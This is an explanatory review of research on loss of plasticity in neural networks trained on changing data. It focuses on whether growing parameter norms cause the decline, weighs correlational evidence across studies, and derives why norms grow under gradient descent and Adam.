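# Parameter norm growth and loss of plasticity in neural networks: the evidence and four proposed mechanisms

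## What is loss of plasticity, and how might a growing parameter norm cause it?

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. In many real applications, the training data changes over time. For example, a program that learns a game by playing it meets new situations as it improves, and a model of consumer taste has to adapt as tastes change. Networks trained for a long time on changing data often become slower at learning from new data, a problem called loss of plasticity. By then their weights have usually grown larger as well. Researchers still disagree about whether this growth causes the slowdown and, if so, how.

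*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) gives one of the clearest demonstrations. The study trained a convolutional network, a standard design for images, on a long sequence of small tasks. Each task was to tell apart a new pair of classes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. The tasks did not get harder. Early in the run, the network classified up to 88% of unseen test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, it did slightly better than a linear model at some step sizes and worse at others, and its accuracy declined at every step size tested. The usual remedy in practice is to train a new network from scratch on the old and new data together, which can cost millions of dollars for a large language model.

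### Compared with a fresh network

A network has lost plasticity if it learns a new task less well than a freshly initialised network of the same design would with the same amount of training. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) use essentially this definition in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*. They treat plasticity as how good a starting point a given set of weights is for further training.

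The comparison with a fresh network matters because accuracy can also fall when tasks get harder. Dohare and colleagues trained an 18-layer network with batch normalization (a kind of normalization layer, explained below) on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, adding five classes at a time. Telling 100 classes apart is harder than telling five apart, so accuracy would drop even in a healthy network. They therefore trained a new network from scratch at every stage and compared the two. At first the older network did better, since its earlier training helped. After 40 classes it began to fall behind, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower.

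The amount of plasticity an experimenter reports also depends partly on how long the network trains. *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) found that networks that had lost plasticity had shallower loss curves on a new task. The curves did not level off early at a high loss, as they would have if training had got stuck in a bad minimum, so with more steps such a network might well catch up. The definition also doesn't imply permanent damage. A network can enter a region where learning is slow and later leave it, although even a temporary slowdown can do harm in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards and gathers its own data.

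Loss of plasticity differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network learns task A, then task B, and now does badly on A. A network that has lost plasticity has trouble learning B. To separate the two, Dohare and colleagues kept training their network on the old CIFAR-100 classes while they added new ones, so forgetting could not explain the drop in performance.

Loss of plasticity is also distinct from poorer generalisation, meaning worse results on examples that the network did not train on. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) separates trainability, the ability to lower the loss on current data, from generalizability, the ability to carry those gains over to unseen data. A network that cannot lower its loss has no gains to carry over, but a network can fit its training data well and still do badly on new examples. In the strict sense, loss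 of plasticity is loss of trainability, but the literature does not always measure it that way. Lyle's papers measure how well a network fits its training targets, while Dohare and colleagues measure accuracy on test images, so the declines they report may combine loss of trainability with poorer generalisation.

### Two ways to measure it

Researchers usually study loss of plasticity with a sequence of random-label tasks. The experimenter randomly labels a fixed set of images and trains the network until it has memorised the labels, then repeatedly redraws all the labels and continues training from the current weights. Random labels contain no pattern, so nothing useful carries over between tasks, and every task is equally hard for a fresh network. Any downward trend in performance therefore comes from the network or its optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes). In *Disentangling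 the Causes*, Lyle and colleagues mostly used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 75,000 optimizer steps per task and typically 20 tasks. They first tuned the learning rates so that each kind of network could solve a single task.

This test is harsh partly because the labels change suddenly. When Lyle and colleagues (2023) trained a small fully connected network on random labels for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the Adam optimizer became unstable soon after the labels changed, and most of the network's units stopped responding altogether. Adam divides its steps by a running estimate of recent gradient size. A network that has memorised its labels has tiny gradients, so when new labels make the gradients jump, the estimate lags behind and Adam takes very large steps. Changing two optimizer settings fixed the instability, so some of the dramatic collapses in this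 kind of test are caused by the optimizer's default settings.

Networks lose less plasticity when tasks change gradually. One experiment in *Disentangling the Causes* redrew only a fraction of the labels at a time, but more often, to keep the total amount of relabelling equal. Redrawing 1% at a time barely affected learning, while redrawing 10% was enough to cause a rapid decline. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) criticizes research in this area for assuming abrupt task changes, which are less realistic, and finds a smaller loss of plasticity when change is gradual. In *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026), supervised fine-tuning on one task after another made later tasks slightly harder to fit, but the loss of plasticity stayed limited. That experiment reset the optimizer at each switch and was not meant to imitate a long-running learner.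 Random-label sequences are useful for producing and analyzing loss of plasticity, but they are a poor guide to its severity in ordinary systems.

In a probe task, the experimenter pauses the main training, briefly trains a copy of the network on a new task, records how well it does, and then resumes the main training from the saved weights. The 2023 paper used this on reinforcement-learning agents of the DQN type, which learn to estimate the future reward of each possible action. Every 5,000 training steps, the experimenters gave a copy 2,000 steps to fit a random target function, and they repeated this with ten such functions. Each target was $a + \sin(10^5 f(x))$, where $f$ is another randomly initialised network. The factor of $10^5$ makes the target vary so quickly between inputs that it is close to noise. The constant $a$ equals the trained network's current average output. Without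 it, a fresh network would have an unfair advantage because its outputs start near zero.

From such probes Lyle and colleagues built a formal definition. Let $\theta_t$ be the weights at time $t$, and let $\theta_t^*$ be the weights after the optimizer has spent its budget on a probe loss $\ell$ starting from $\theta_t$. Then

$$\mathcal{P}(\theta_t) = b - \mathbb{E}_{\ell}\left[\ell(\theta_t^*)\right]$$

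where $b$ is a baseline loss and the average runs over many random probe losses. The change in plasticity since the start is $\mathcal{P}(\theta_t) - \mathcal{P}(\theta_0)$, which is negative when the network has become a worse learner. The baseline cancels out, so it does not matter how hard the probe is in absolute terms. It does matter what kind of probe it is, and the paper concedes that another set of targets might give other numbers. *Disentangling the Causes* adds a useful refinement by giving the copied network a fresh optimizer, so that a bad score points to the weights and not to stale optimizer estimates.

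### The quantities involved

The parameter norm is the length of the weight vector, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For example, a vector with weights 3 and 4 has a norm of 5. One can compute the norm for a single layer or for the whole network.

The gradient is a list of how fast the loss rises as each weight rises. If there is one weight $w$ and the loss is $w^2$, the gradient at $w = 3$ is 6, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate 0.1 moves $w$ to $3 - 0.1 \times 6 = 2.4$.

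The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. Its largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. For example, the loss $50x^2 + \frac{1}{2}y^2$ has a Hessian with 100 and 1 on the diagonal, so its sharpness is 100. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.03 sends $x$ from 1 to −2 to 4, and it diverges at any rate above 0.02. Below 0.02 it is stable, but $y$ shrinks by less than 2% a step. High sharpness therefore forces a small learning rate, which slows learning in flatter directions.

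Each unit in a network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results to get its pre-activation, and passes that through a fixed nonlinear function. Inputs of 1 and 3 with weights of 2 and −1 give a pre-activation of −1, which the common function ReLU turns into 0 because it replaces negative numbers with zero. A ReLU unit that outputs zero for every input is dead, and no gradient reaches its incoming weights. A ReLU unit whose pre-activation is positive for every input is linearised. Gradients pass through it, but ReLU leaves its pre-activation unchanged, so the unit adds no expressive power. The function tanh flattens out towards 1 and −1. At a pre-activation of 5 its slope is about 0.0002, so almost no gradient gets through, and the unit is called saturated. Doubling all of a unit's weights doubles its pre-activation, which is the simplest reason to suspect that large weights and saturated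 units occur together.

A normalization layer rescales activations to a fixed size. Layer normalization, the most common version in this literature, subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. It maps (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) to the same output, roughly (−1.2, 0, 1.2). Multiplying the weights that feed such a layer by ten therefore doesn't change the network's output, so those weights are called scale-invariant.

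Only the direction of a scale-invariant weight vector affects the network's output, and a step of a given size turns a long vector less than a short one. A perpendicular step of length 1 turns a vector of length 1 by 45 degrees, but a vector of length 10 by less than 6. The effective learning rate is therefore the step size relative to the parameter norm. In a network without normalization layers, larger weights usually change the output, often by a lot. So doubling the norm has different effects in the two kinds of network, and a result about one may not hold for the other.

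The empirical neural tangent kernel, or eNTK, is a matrix that compares inputs. Each entry is the dot product of two gradients of the network's output with respect to the weights, one for each input in a pair. If the gradients for a cat photograph and a truck photograph are nearly collinear, meaning they point along almost the same line, any step that changes the output for the cat also changes it for the truck. If the gradients are orthogonal, the network has to learn each image separately.

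### The four proposed routes

A recent survey of plasticity loss in deep reinforcement learning sorts the proposed explanations into drivers and pathologies. Drivers belong to the learning problem or the training set-up, such as data that keep changing or a very high number of updates per new observation. Pathologies are measurable symptoms inside the network, such as dead units or a sharp loss landscape. The survey treats norm growth as a pathology, but in its tentative causal diagram the growth also causes the other pathologies. Changing data and large regression targets make gradients unstable, unstable gradients make the weights grow, and the growth leads to the other pathologies, which then hurt performance. The survey lists four ways the growth could cause this harm.

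1. The loss landscape gets sharper. As the weights grow, so does the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, and optimization becomes harder. The survey credits this to *Disentangling the Causes*.
2. Units saturate. Large weights push activation functions, or the softmax function that turns a network's scores into probabilities, into their flat regions. Gradients stop getting through and part of the network's capacity goes unused. The credit goes to the same paper.
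3. The gradients lose their structure and become collinear, sparse or both. A network with collinear gradients over-generalises and may end up giving similar outputs to every input, while one that under-generalises can only memorise. Here too the survey cites *Disentangling the Causes*.
4. The effective learning rate changes. In the survey's account the gradient grows along with the weights and training becomes unstable. The source is Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning*.

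The survey presents these causal links as hypotheses. Even for sharpness, perhaps the most intuitive of the four mechanisms, it notes that the evidence is a correlation between parameter norm and Hessian eigenvalue, and that nobody knows whether it holds generally or only for certain architectures and activation functions.

Two of the four summaries also need correcting against the papers they summarise. *Disentangling the Causes* does show degenerate eNTKs in three networks. One had trained on regression targets with a large mean. Another, a ReLU network, had accumulated many dead units while memorising random labels. The third used Leaky ReLU, which scales negative inputs down instead of setting them to zero, and had a milder version of the same pattern. Lyle and colleagues connect these patterns to target size and the units' behaviour. They discuss norm growth in relation to sharpness,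 uneven growth across layers and saturation, but not gradient structure. Norm growth may still cause degenerate eNTKs, but the evidence for that has to come from another source.

The survey's account of the effective learning rate fits one kind of network and is backwards for the other. When Lyle and colleagues tested a network without normalization layers, its gradients grew with its weights. In the same network with layer normalization, the gradients shrank as the weights grew, and their main concern is that the effective learning rate falls so far that learning nearly stops. Performance on later tasks suffered in both networks. *A Unified Noise-Curvature View of Loss of Trainability* (2025) finds that, with Adam, weight growth accompanies an effective step size that drifts upward from task to task, even under an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights. The direction of the effect may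 therefore depend as much on the optimizer as on the architecture.

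## How consistently does norm growth accompany lost plasticity?

The survey's four mechanisms all begin with a growing parameter norm. If this growth causes loss of plasticity, networks with larger weights should usually learn less well, at least among networks of the same kind. This is true of networks that memorise one set of random labels after another. In other settings the correlation is weak or absent, and in a few the networks with the largest weights learn best.

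Researchers measure the size of the weights in different ways, which can affect whether they find growth. Lyle and colleagues use the parameter norm, while several other groups use the average weight magnitude, the mean of the weights' absolute values. The two can move in opposite directions. Four weights of 1 have a norm of 2 and an average magnitude of 1. If three of them shrink to 0 while the fourth grows to 3, the norm rises to 3 and the average magnitude falls to 0.75.

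### Growth and loss together

In 2024 Lyle and colleagues trained several architectures on re-randomised CIFAR-10 labels for 15 million optimizer steps, or 200 tasks at their usual 75,000 steps each. The norm grew and performance on new tasks fell in every architecture, with or without normalization layers. Networks with normalization layers got steadily worse as their norm grew, while in networks without them the norm rose sharply early on and then levelled off because units had saturated.

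Norm growth accompanied lost plasticity in every architecture, but a single training run cannot separate the effect of the norm from that of everything else that changes during training. The norm rises over the run and plasticity falls, so the two correlate whether or not one affects the other. The number of optimizer steps would correlate with plasticity just as well. Lyle and colleagues give a similar warning about the norm and the drift of pre-activations away from their initial distribution. Weights and features both have to change as a network learns, so they can correlate even if neither causes the other to change.

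The same difficulty affects the measurements in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), the preprint of Dohare and colleagues' 2024 study. They trained feed-forward ReLU networks on Online Permuted MNIST, a sequence of tasks that each scramble the pixels of the same digits in a new order. As the networks lost plasticity, their average weight magnitude grew steadily and the share of dead units rose at every step size. The effective rank of the features also fell, meaning that the units' outputs varied in fewer independent ways. Dohare and colleagues concluded that dead units were one cause of the loss, but noted only that large weights often go with unstable learning. Because all these changes happened together, the curves cannot show which of them caused the loss.

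A fairer comparison is between networks that have trained for the same time, to see whether those with larger weights learn worse. Juliani and Ash (2024) made this comparison in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using agents trained by PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that learns only from data the agent's current behaviour produces. The agents collected blue jewels and avoided red ones in small mazes. They trained for ten rounds on 100 mazes at a time, and between rounds Juliani and Ash scrambled the input pixels, replaced the mazes, or added new ones. They tested an ordinary network and a range of published remedies for plasticity loss. For each, they compared the final size of the weights, relative to their initial size, with the change in reward since the first round, averaging over five runs.

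Weight magnitude and the number of dead units correlated significantly with the change in reward (p < 0.05). Gradient magnitude and the size of the weight changes did not, although earlier studies of agents that learn from stored data had linked each of these to plasticity loss. When Juliani and Ash fitted a single regression with five measurements, weight magnitude and gradient magnitude predicted reward on the training mazes (p < 0.01). The number of dead units no longer did, apparently because weight magnitude accounted for the same differences in reward. On mazes the agents had not trained on, only the number of dead units predicted reward.

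Every agent trained for the same ten rounds, so a shared trend over time cannot produce this correlation. However, each data point was a training method, and several of these methods shrink the weights by design. Shrink-and-perturb, for example, scales every weight down and then adds a little random noise. Even if only the noise helped, smaller weights would still correlate with higher reward. Juliani and Ash left out the agents with layer normalization because it directly affects weight magnitude, even though it had cured the loss of plasticity on the training mazes. The correlation therefore applies only to networks without normalization layers, and Juliani and Ash do not present it as proof of a cause.

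### Growth without loss

Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues (2023), in *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity*, looked for counterexamples in a deliberately easy setting. They trained feed-forward networks on a sequence of random-label tasks using 1,280 MNIST images, few enough for a linear model to memorise. Each task lasted 200 passes through the data, and they repeated the experiment with 30 random seeds. They varied only the activation function, comparing ReLU, Leaky ReLU, tanh and the identity function, which passes the pre-activation on unchanged. At the end of each task they recorded the sum of the weights' absolute values.

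The identity network's weights kept growing, seemingly without limit, yet its error stayed low on every task. The ReLU network's weights stopped growing, but its error kept rising until it exceeded the identity network's. Lewandowski and colleagues concluded that weight growth does not consistently explain loss of plasticity. They proposed instead that networks lose plasticity as the loss surface becomes flat in more and more directions.

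These counterexamples only partly undermine the norm hypothesis. The identity function has no flat region, so growing weights cannot saturate any units. If large weights do harm through saturation, their growth should be harmless in an identity network. The identity result does count against the stronger claim that large weights slow learning in every kind of network. The ReLU network's weights grew before they levelled off, so its result shows that plasticity loss can continue after growth stops, but not that it can occur without growth.

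The length of the experiment also matters. The tanh network kept its plasticity in the original run but lost it when Lewandowski and colleagues continued the experiment for more tasks. Lyle and colleagues trained networks on wildlife-camera photographs for 40,000 steps, changing the camera location every 2,000 steps. The network with layer normalization but no L2 penalty had the largest norm growth of those they compared, yet it learned later locations better than a network that started afresh at each one. Lyle and colleagues attributed this to the short run, since their random-label experiment lasted 15 million steps.

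They saw something similar in an agent that learned to play the Atari game Seaquest. The agent's parameter norm grew only modestly and stayed several orders of magnitude below the level that had caused trouble in image classification. Norm growth may therefore be harmless until the weights are very large. If so, many ordinary experiments would end too early to show an effect.

Plasticity can also decline while the norm stays under control. In the wildlife experiment, the network with an L2 penalty but no layer normalization got worse as it moved between locations, even though the penalty limited its weight norm. Lyle and colleagues attribute the decline to drifting pre-activations, which makes this network a clearer example of plasticity loss without norm growth than the ReLU network.

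### Language models

Most of this evidence comes from small networks and artificial tasks. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the same pattern in transformers, the standard architecture for language models. Their models had 5 million to 314 million parameters, excluding the embedding table that turns words into vectors, and all used layer normalization. Each model trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) per language, then repeated the cycle with fresh text. After each cycle, a copy of the model trained on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which was not in the cycle. The researchers reset the optimizer before every task, so stale optimizer estimates could not explain a decline.

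They measured the area under the loss curve on the Vietnamese task, where a smaller area means faster learning. Every model eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese, and the smaller ones declined sooner. The 5-million-parameter model began to decline right after the first cycle, and the 83-million-parameter model after the seventh.

The average weight magnitude also tended to rise, but the rise did not coincide with the loss of plasticity. In the 53-million-parameter model, it rose steadily from the first cycle to the seventh, while the model was still getting better at learning Vietnamese. The 106-million-parameter model's performance began to decline at the eighth cycle, and its average weight magnitude then fell steadily until the twentieth. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues concluded that weight magnitude alone does not fully explain the loss of plasticity.

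The 53-million-parameter model's improvement does not establish that it kept its general ability to learn, because practice on other languages makes Vietnamese easier and could hide a decline. The study cannot separate the two effects because it compares each model with itself after the first cycle, not with a freshly initialised network. The improvements were also small, at only 0.5% for the 53-million-parameter model and little more than 1.5% for the largest. Growing weights could have done some harm during those early cycles without outweighing the benefit of the extra practice.

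The falling magnitude in the 106-million-parameter model is harder to dismiss. But the measure averages over every weight outside the embedding table, so it can fall while the parameter norm rises, or while the weights of a single layer grow. The model's tenth layer was unusual in that nearly 80% of its units had become dormant, meaning that their average activity was at most 1% of the layer's average. A single figure for the whole network would show little of what happened in that layer.

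### Larger weights in the better learners

In 2023 Lyle and colleagues tested several popular explanations at once. They trained 128 DQN agents, varying the task, the images, the optimizer and the random seed. The tasks were based on image classification. The agent saw a picture and chose one of ten actions, and in the easiest version it earned a reward if the action matched the picture's class. Another version used random labels, and a third rewarded only one of the classes. The networks were small, either fully connected or convolutional, and had no normalization layers. The researchers measured plasticity at intervals with the random-function probe tasks described earlier.

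They then plotted plasticity against weight norm, with one point per training run. Among agents that saw CIFAR-10 photographs, those with larger norms had lost more plasticity. Among agents that saw MNIST digits, the correlation was slight and in the opposite direction. The correlation between plasticity and the rank of the weight matrices also changed sign between the two sets of images. The correlations for feature rank and the number of inactive units changed sign with the reward structure. All of the correlations were weak, and many tasks showed none.

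The slight negative correlation on MNIST is good evidence against a strong positive one, but poor evidence that larger weights help. If the 128 agents divided evenly between the two sets of images, each correlation rests on about 64 runs, and with that many runs, chance alone often produces correlations of about 0.12 in either direction between unrelated quantities.

*Load Balancing Neurons* (Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling, 2026) later found a much stronger reversal. It compared methods for preserving plasticity on two benchmarks that Dohare and colleagues had used, the sequence of ImageNet class pairs and the growing set of CIFAR-100 classes. It focused on how often each ReLU unit is active, but also measured the size of the weights.

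On the ImageNet sequence, weight size had no consistent link to plasticity. It depended mostly on whether the network had batch normalization. Three methods without it ended with weight magnitudes below 0.13, while six methods with it ended above 0.54. Within each group, the methods followed no consistent order. The ordinary network without batch normalization lost accuracy quickly, while the network with batch normalization and an L2 penalty kept learning well and had much larger weights. But the weight sizes of these two networks are not directly comparable, because batch normalization makes a network's output insensitive to the scale of the weights that feed into it.

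The CIFAR-100 benchmark gives a cleaner comparison, because all eight methods used the same 18-layer network with batch normalization and the same weight decay. Here the methods with larger weights generally had fewer dormant units. Robine and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of −0.95 between the two measures, where −1 would mean that they ranked the methods in exactly opposite orders.

On this benchmark, ordinary continual training left 50% of the units dormant, and ReDO, which resets inactive units, left 62% dormant. These two methods ended with the smallest weights. The two methods with the fewest dormant units ended with the largest weights. One of them, a penalty that pulls weights towards their initial values, had the best accuracy among the existing methods shown. The other, Robine and colleagues' own method, was more accurate still. It shifts each unit's pre-activations so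 that the unit is active on about half the inputs, but the shift also makes some of the network's other parameters grow, which exaggerates the size of its weights.

The correlation of −0.95 is with dormant units rather than accuracy, so it measures plasticity only indirectly. But the accuracy results also link large weights to healthy networks on this benchmark.

### How a harmful norm can fail to correlate

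Lyle and colleagues explain how norm growth can cause loss of plasticity without the two being consistently correlated. Almost no gradient reaches the incoming weights of a saturated or dead unit, so those weights barely change. If all the units in a network saturate early, its norm stops growing, while a network with some working units keeps learning and its norm keeps growing. The network that can no longer learn therefore has the smaller norm at the end of training.

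An invented example shows how this affects a correlation. Suppose three networks finish training with norms of 20, 40 and 60, then reach accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% on a new task. The correlation between norm and accuracy is −1. Now add a fourth network whose units all saturated when its norm reached 30, and which reaches only 10% on the new task. The correlation across the four networks is about +0.07. Norm growth caused the accuracy loss in all four, but the plot would suggest that the norm hardly matters.

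Weight decay makes this effect stronger. Gradients keep a working unit's weights from shrinking away, but a dead unit receives no gradient, so its weights keep decaying. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step multiplies a dead unit's weights by 0.9999, so after 10,000 steps they have shrunk to 37% of their original size. The least plastic networks can therefore end up with the smallest weights, which is how Robine and colleagues explain their CIFAR-100 result. Something similar may have happened in the 106-million-parameter language model, which was also trained with weight decay, although dormant units in that kind of network can still receive some gradient.

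The argument does not depend on complete saturation. Suppose that the damage to plasticity, $L$, depends on both the norm $N$ and the share of dead units $D$:

$$L = aN + bD$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive, so that both quantities do harm. The covariance between damage and norm, which has the same sign as their correlation, is then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(L, N) = a\,\mathrm{Var}(N) + b\,\mathrm{Cov}(N, D).$$

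The first term on the right is positive. If networks with more dead units have smaller weights, the second term is negative and can outweigh the first. Networks with larger norms then show less damage, even though the norm itself does harm. To see the norm's effect, one has to compare networks with the same share of dead units. The regression by Juliani and Ash does roughly this by including dead units as a predictor. Weight magnitude still predicted reward on the training mazes, so in their networks the norm helped predict reward beyond what dead units could.

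Saturation probably does not explain every mismatch. Lyle and colleagues (2023) stress that networks often lose plasticity without any saturated units. Their MNIST agents may have shown the opposite pattern for another reason, or by chance.

### What a reversed sign rules out

Lyle and colleagues argued in their 2023 paper that these reversals rule out the parameter norm as a causal factor. They reasoned that a quantity that explains loss of plasticity should correlate with it in the same direction across experiments, but the norm goes with more plasticity in some settings and less in others. Their premise comes from research on causal inference, which treats a relationship that holds when conditions change as a sign of a real cause.

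That inference is sound only if nothing but the norm affects plasticity, or if the other influences stay fixed. In the equation above, the link between weight size and dead units could change between experiments while $a$ and $b$ stayed the same. The correlation between norm and damage would then change sign, even though the effect of the norm had not changed.

A reversed correlation does not show that a quantity has no causal effect. In the 2023 experiments, the correlation between inactive units and lost plasticity changed sign with the reward structure, just as the correlation for parameter norm changed sign with the images. Yet the same paper explains that gradient descent cannot train a network whose units are all saturated, so inactive units can prevent learning.

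A reversal refutes the claim that the norm alone determines plasticity, as well as any general rule that networks with larger weights learn less well. The introduction to the 2023 paper claims only that none of the quantities tested is the sole cause of loss of plasticity. A year later, *Disentangling the Causes*, with the same lead author, described the norm as a possible cause whose relationship with plasticity need not be monotone. The reversals could occur whether norm growth harms some networks or none. Distinguishing these possibilities requires changing the norm while keeping the rest of the network as similar as possible.

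The reversals are a more serious problem for anyone who only wants a warning sign. Watching the average weight magnitude of the 53-million-parameter model would have led to a false warning while the model was still improving. In *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) tested how well other indicators work as warning signs. They saved many copies of small ReLU networks during training, then checked how often an indicator correctly picked the better learner from a pair of copies, where guessing would be right half the time.

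The share of active units correctly predicted which copy of a network would learn better 67% of the time on a regression problem but only 35% of the time on permuted MNIST, where copies with more active units usually learned worse. A measure based on the gradient for the new task was correct 99% and 91% of the time, respectively. Wang and colleagues did not test the parameter norm, but like the share of active units, it does not depend on the next task.

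They also proved that this omission can matter. They constructed a small ReLU network whose features are highly varied, but which cannot reduce its loss at all on one set of labels because the necessary correction lies in a direction its features do not cover. The same network, with the same parameter norm, can learn when given different labels for the same inputs.

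## Why does the parameter norm grow, and why do changing tasks speed it up?

Gradient descent has no built-in preference for long weight vectors, yet weights usually lengthen when nothing holds them back. The arithmetic of a single training step shows why. If $w$ is the weight vector before the step and $s$ is the step, then

$$\|w+s\|^2 = \|w\|^2 + 2\,w\cdot s + \|s\|^2.$$

The middle term is positive when the step points away from zero and negative when it points back towards zero. The last term is the squared length of the step, so it is positive whatever the direction. The norm can therefore grow because larger weights lower the loss, or because training keeps taking steps.

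### Larger weights lower the cross-entropy loss

Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. With two classes, the loss on an example depends only on the margin $z$, the correct class's score minus the other class's score:

$$\ell = \log(1 + e^{-z}).$$

Once a network classifies every training example correctly, multiplying all its scores by a number above 1 always lowers the loss, so no finite set of weights is best. The loss is 0.127 at a margin of 2, 0.018 at 4 and 0.0003 at 8, and it never reaches zero. In a four-layer ReLU network without biases or normalization layers, making every weight 19% larger doubles the scores, because each layer multiplies them by 1.19. In a network with normalization layers, reducing the loss this way enlarges mainly the final layer's weights, because rescaling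 the weights that feed the normalization layers doesn't change the scores.

The pull toward larger weights depends on the network being able to fit the data. If some examples stay misclassified, larger scores raise the loss on them, and some finite scale is best. A network can fit even random labels if it is big enough to memorise them. In *Disentangling the Causes*, Lyle and colleagues expected small weights to make random labels harder to memorise, so they weakened the L2 penalty tenfold in networks with layer normalization. In convolutional networks, this closed much of the accuracy gap between penalised and unpenalised versions, though they also gave each task more steps, which may explain part of the gain. Fully connected networks stayed close to 100% accuracy even under the stronger penalty, so they could memorise the labels without very large weights.

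The pull also weakens as the margin grows, because the slope of the loss with respect to the margin has size $1/(1+e^{z})$, which is only 0.0003 at a margin of 8. A task switch then reverses the pull. If the two labels swap, the margin of 8 becomes −8, the loss rises to about 8, and shrinking the scores now lowers it. Lyle and colleagues saw the scores shrink over the first hundred or so steps after they redrew MNIST labels. Cross-entropy therefore explains why weights lengthen within a task, but gives little reason to expect them to be longer at the end of each task than at the end of the previous one.

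### Every step adds length

In scale-invariant layers, the norm grows even though the loss does not depend on it. Heo, Chun and colleagues (2020), in *AdamP*, give a short derivation. If $f(cw) = f(w)$ for every positive $c$, the derivative of $f(cw)$ with respect to $c$ is zero, and at $c = 1$ that derivative is $w \cdot \nabla f(w)$. The gradient is therefore perpendicular to the weights, and the middle term of the step equation vanishes:

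$$\|w_{t+1}\|^2 = \|w_t\|^2 + \eta^2\|\nabla f(w_t)\|^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. This growth law, which Heo and colleagues take from *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization* (2018), is Pythagoras' theorem with the old weights and the step as the two short sides. It applies to a large part of many networks. By Heo and colleagues' count, 95.5% of the parameters in ResNet-18 and 91.8% in ResNet-50, two standard image networks, are scale-invariant.

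Suppose a weight vector starts with a norm of 10 and every step is perpendicular to it, with length 0.1. Each step adds 0.01 to the squared norm. After 10,000 steps the squared norm is 200 and the norm is about 14. After a million steps the squared norm is 10,100 and the norm is about 100. In the long run, the norm grows with the square root of the number of steps. An appendix to *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning*, by Lyle and colleagues, mistakenly gives growth in proportion to the number of steps for this idealised case. Linear growth would need steps that point along the weights, and a million of those would take the norm to about 100,000.

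Plain gradient descent grows the weights more slowly still, because the gradient of a scale-invariant function shrinks as the weight norm grows. If the step length is 0.1 at a norm of 10 and falls in inverse proportion to the norm, the norm reaches only about 13 after 10,000 steps and 38 after a million. The norm grows with the fourth root of the number of steps. *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026), which studies a different optimizer, mentions both rates and notes that real networks are only approximately scale-invariant. Biases, residual connections (which let a signal skip layers) and an unnormalised last layer break exact scale invariance.

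Adam's steps are only roughly perpendicular to the weights, because Adam divides each weight's gradient by a separate number, which changes the direction of the step. For example, the gradient (1, −3) is perpendicular to the weights (3, 1), but dividing each entry by its own size gives (1, −1), which is not perpendicular to them. Depending on the signs, the change in direction can increase or decrease the norm of the weights.

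Adam also uses momentum, so each step includes a fading share of earlier gradients. In a scale-invariant layer, this pushes the weights outward, because they have already moved along the earlier steps and repeating part of those steps moves them further in the same direction. Heo and colleagues calculate that, with the common momentum setting of 0.9, the squared norm can grow 19 times as fast as under plain gradient descent. In the example above, the norm would be about 45 after 10,000 steps and 436 after a million. The calculation assumes that steps are equally long with and without momentum, which Heo and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption.

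Weight decay can stop the growth. At each step it removes a fixed fraction of the squared norm, while the step adds a fixed amount, so the two eventually balance. *Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks* (2019) gives the norm at which this happens, which is equivalent to

$$\|w\| = \frac{\|s\|}{\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}},$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the weight decay. With steps of length 0.1, a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1, the norm settles at about 7. Doubling the step length doubles this figure, so anything that lengthens the steps also raises the level at which the weights settle.

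### Long steps after a task switch

Task switches lengthen Adam's steps, at least for a while. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of recent gradients $g_t$ and one of their squares:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)g_t^2.$$

Adam's step is roughly $-\eta\, m_t/\sqrt{v_t}$, where $m_t$ is a running average of the gradient and $v_t$ is a running average of its square. With the usual settings, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, $m_t$ covers about 10 steps and $v_t$ about 1,000. When gradients keep a steady size, the ratio $m_t/\sqrt{v_t}$ is at most about 1 in magnitude, so no step moves a weight much further than the learning rate $\eta$.

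In the two-class example, a label swap raises the slope of the loss from 0.0003 to almost 1, a factor of about 3,000. The average $m_t$ adjusts to the new gradients within tens of steps, but most of the weight in $v_t$ is still on the tiny gradients from the end of the previous task. Adam therefore divides a large $m_t$ by a much smaller $\sqrt{v_t}$.

Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Adam on Local Time*, worked out how large the steps become. They assumed that a weight's gradient holds steady for a long time, then jumps by a factor of $k$ and stays there. The size of the $n$th step after the jump, relative to an ordinary step, is

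$$u_n = \frac{\beta_1^{n} + k(1-\beta_1^{n})}{\sqrt{\beta_2^{n} + k^2(1-\beta_2^{n})}}.$$

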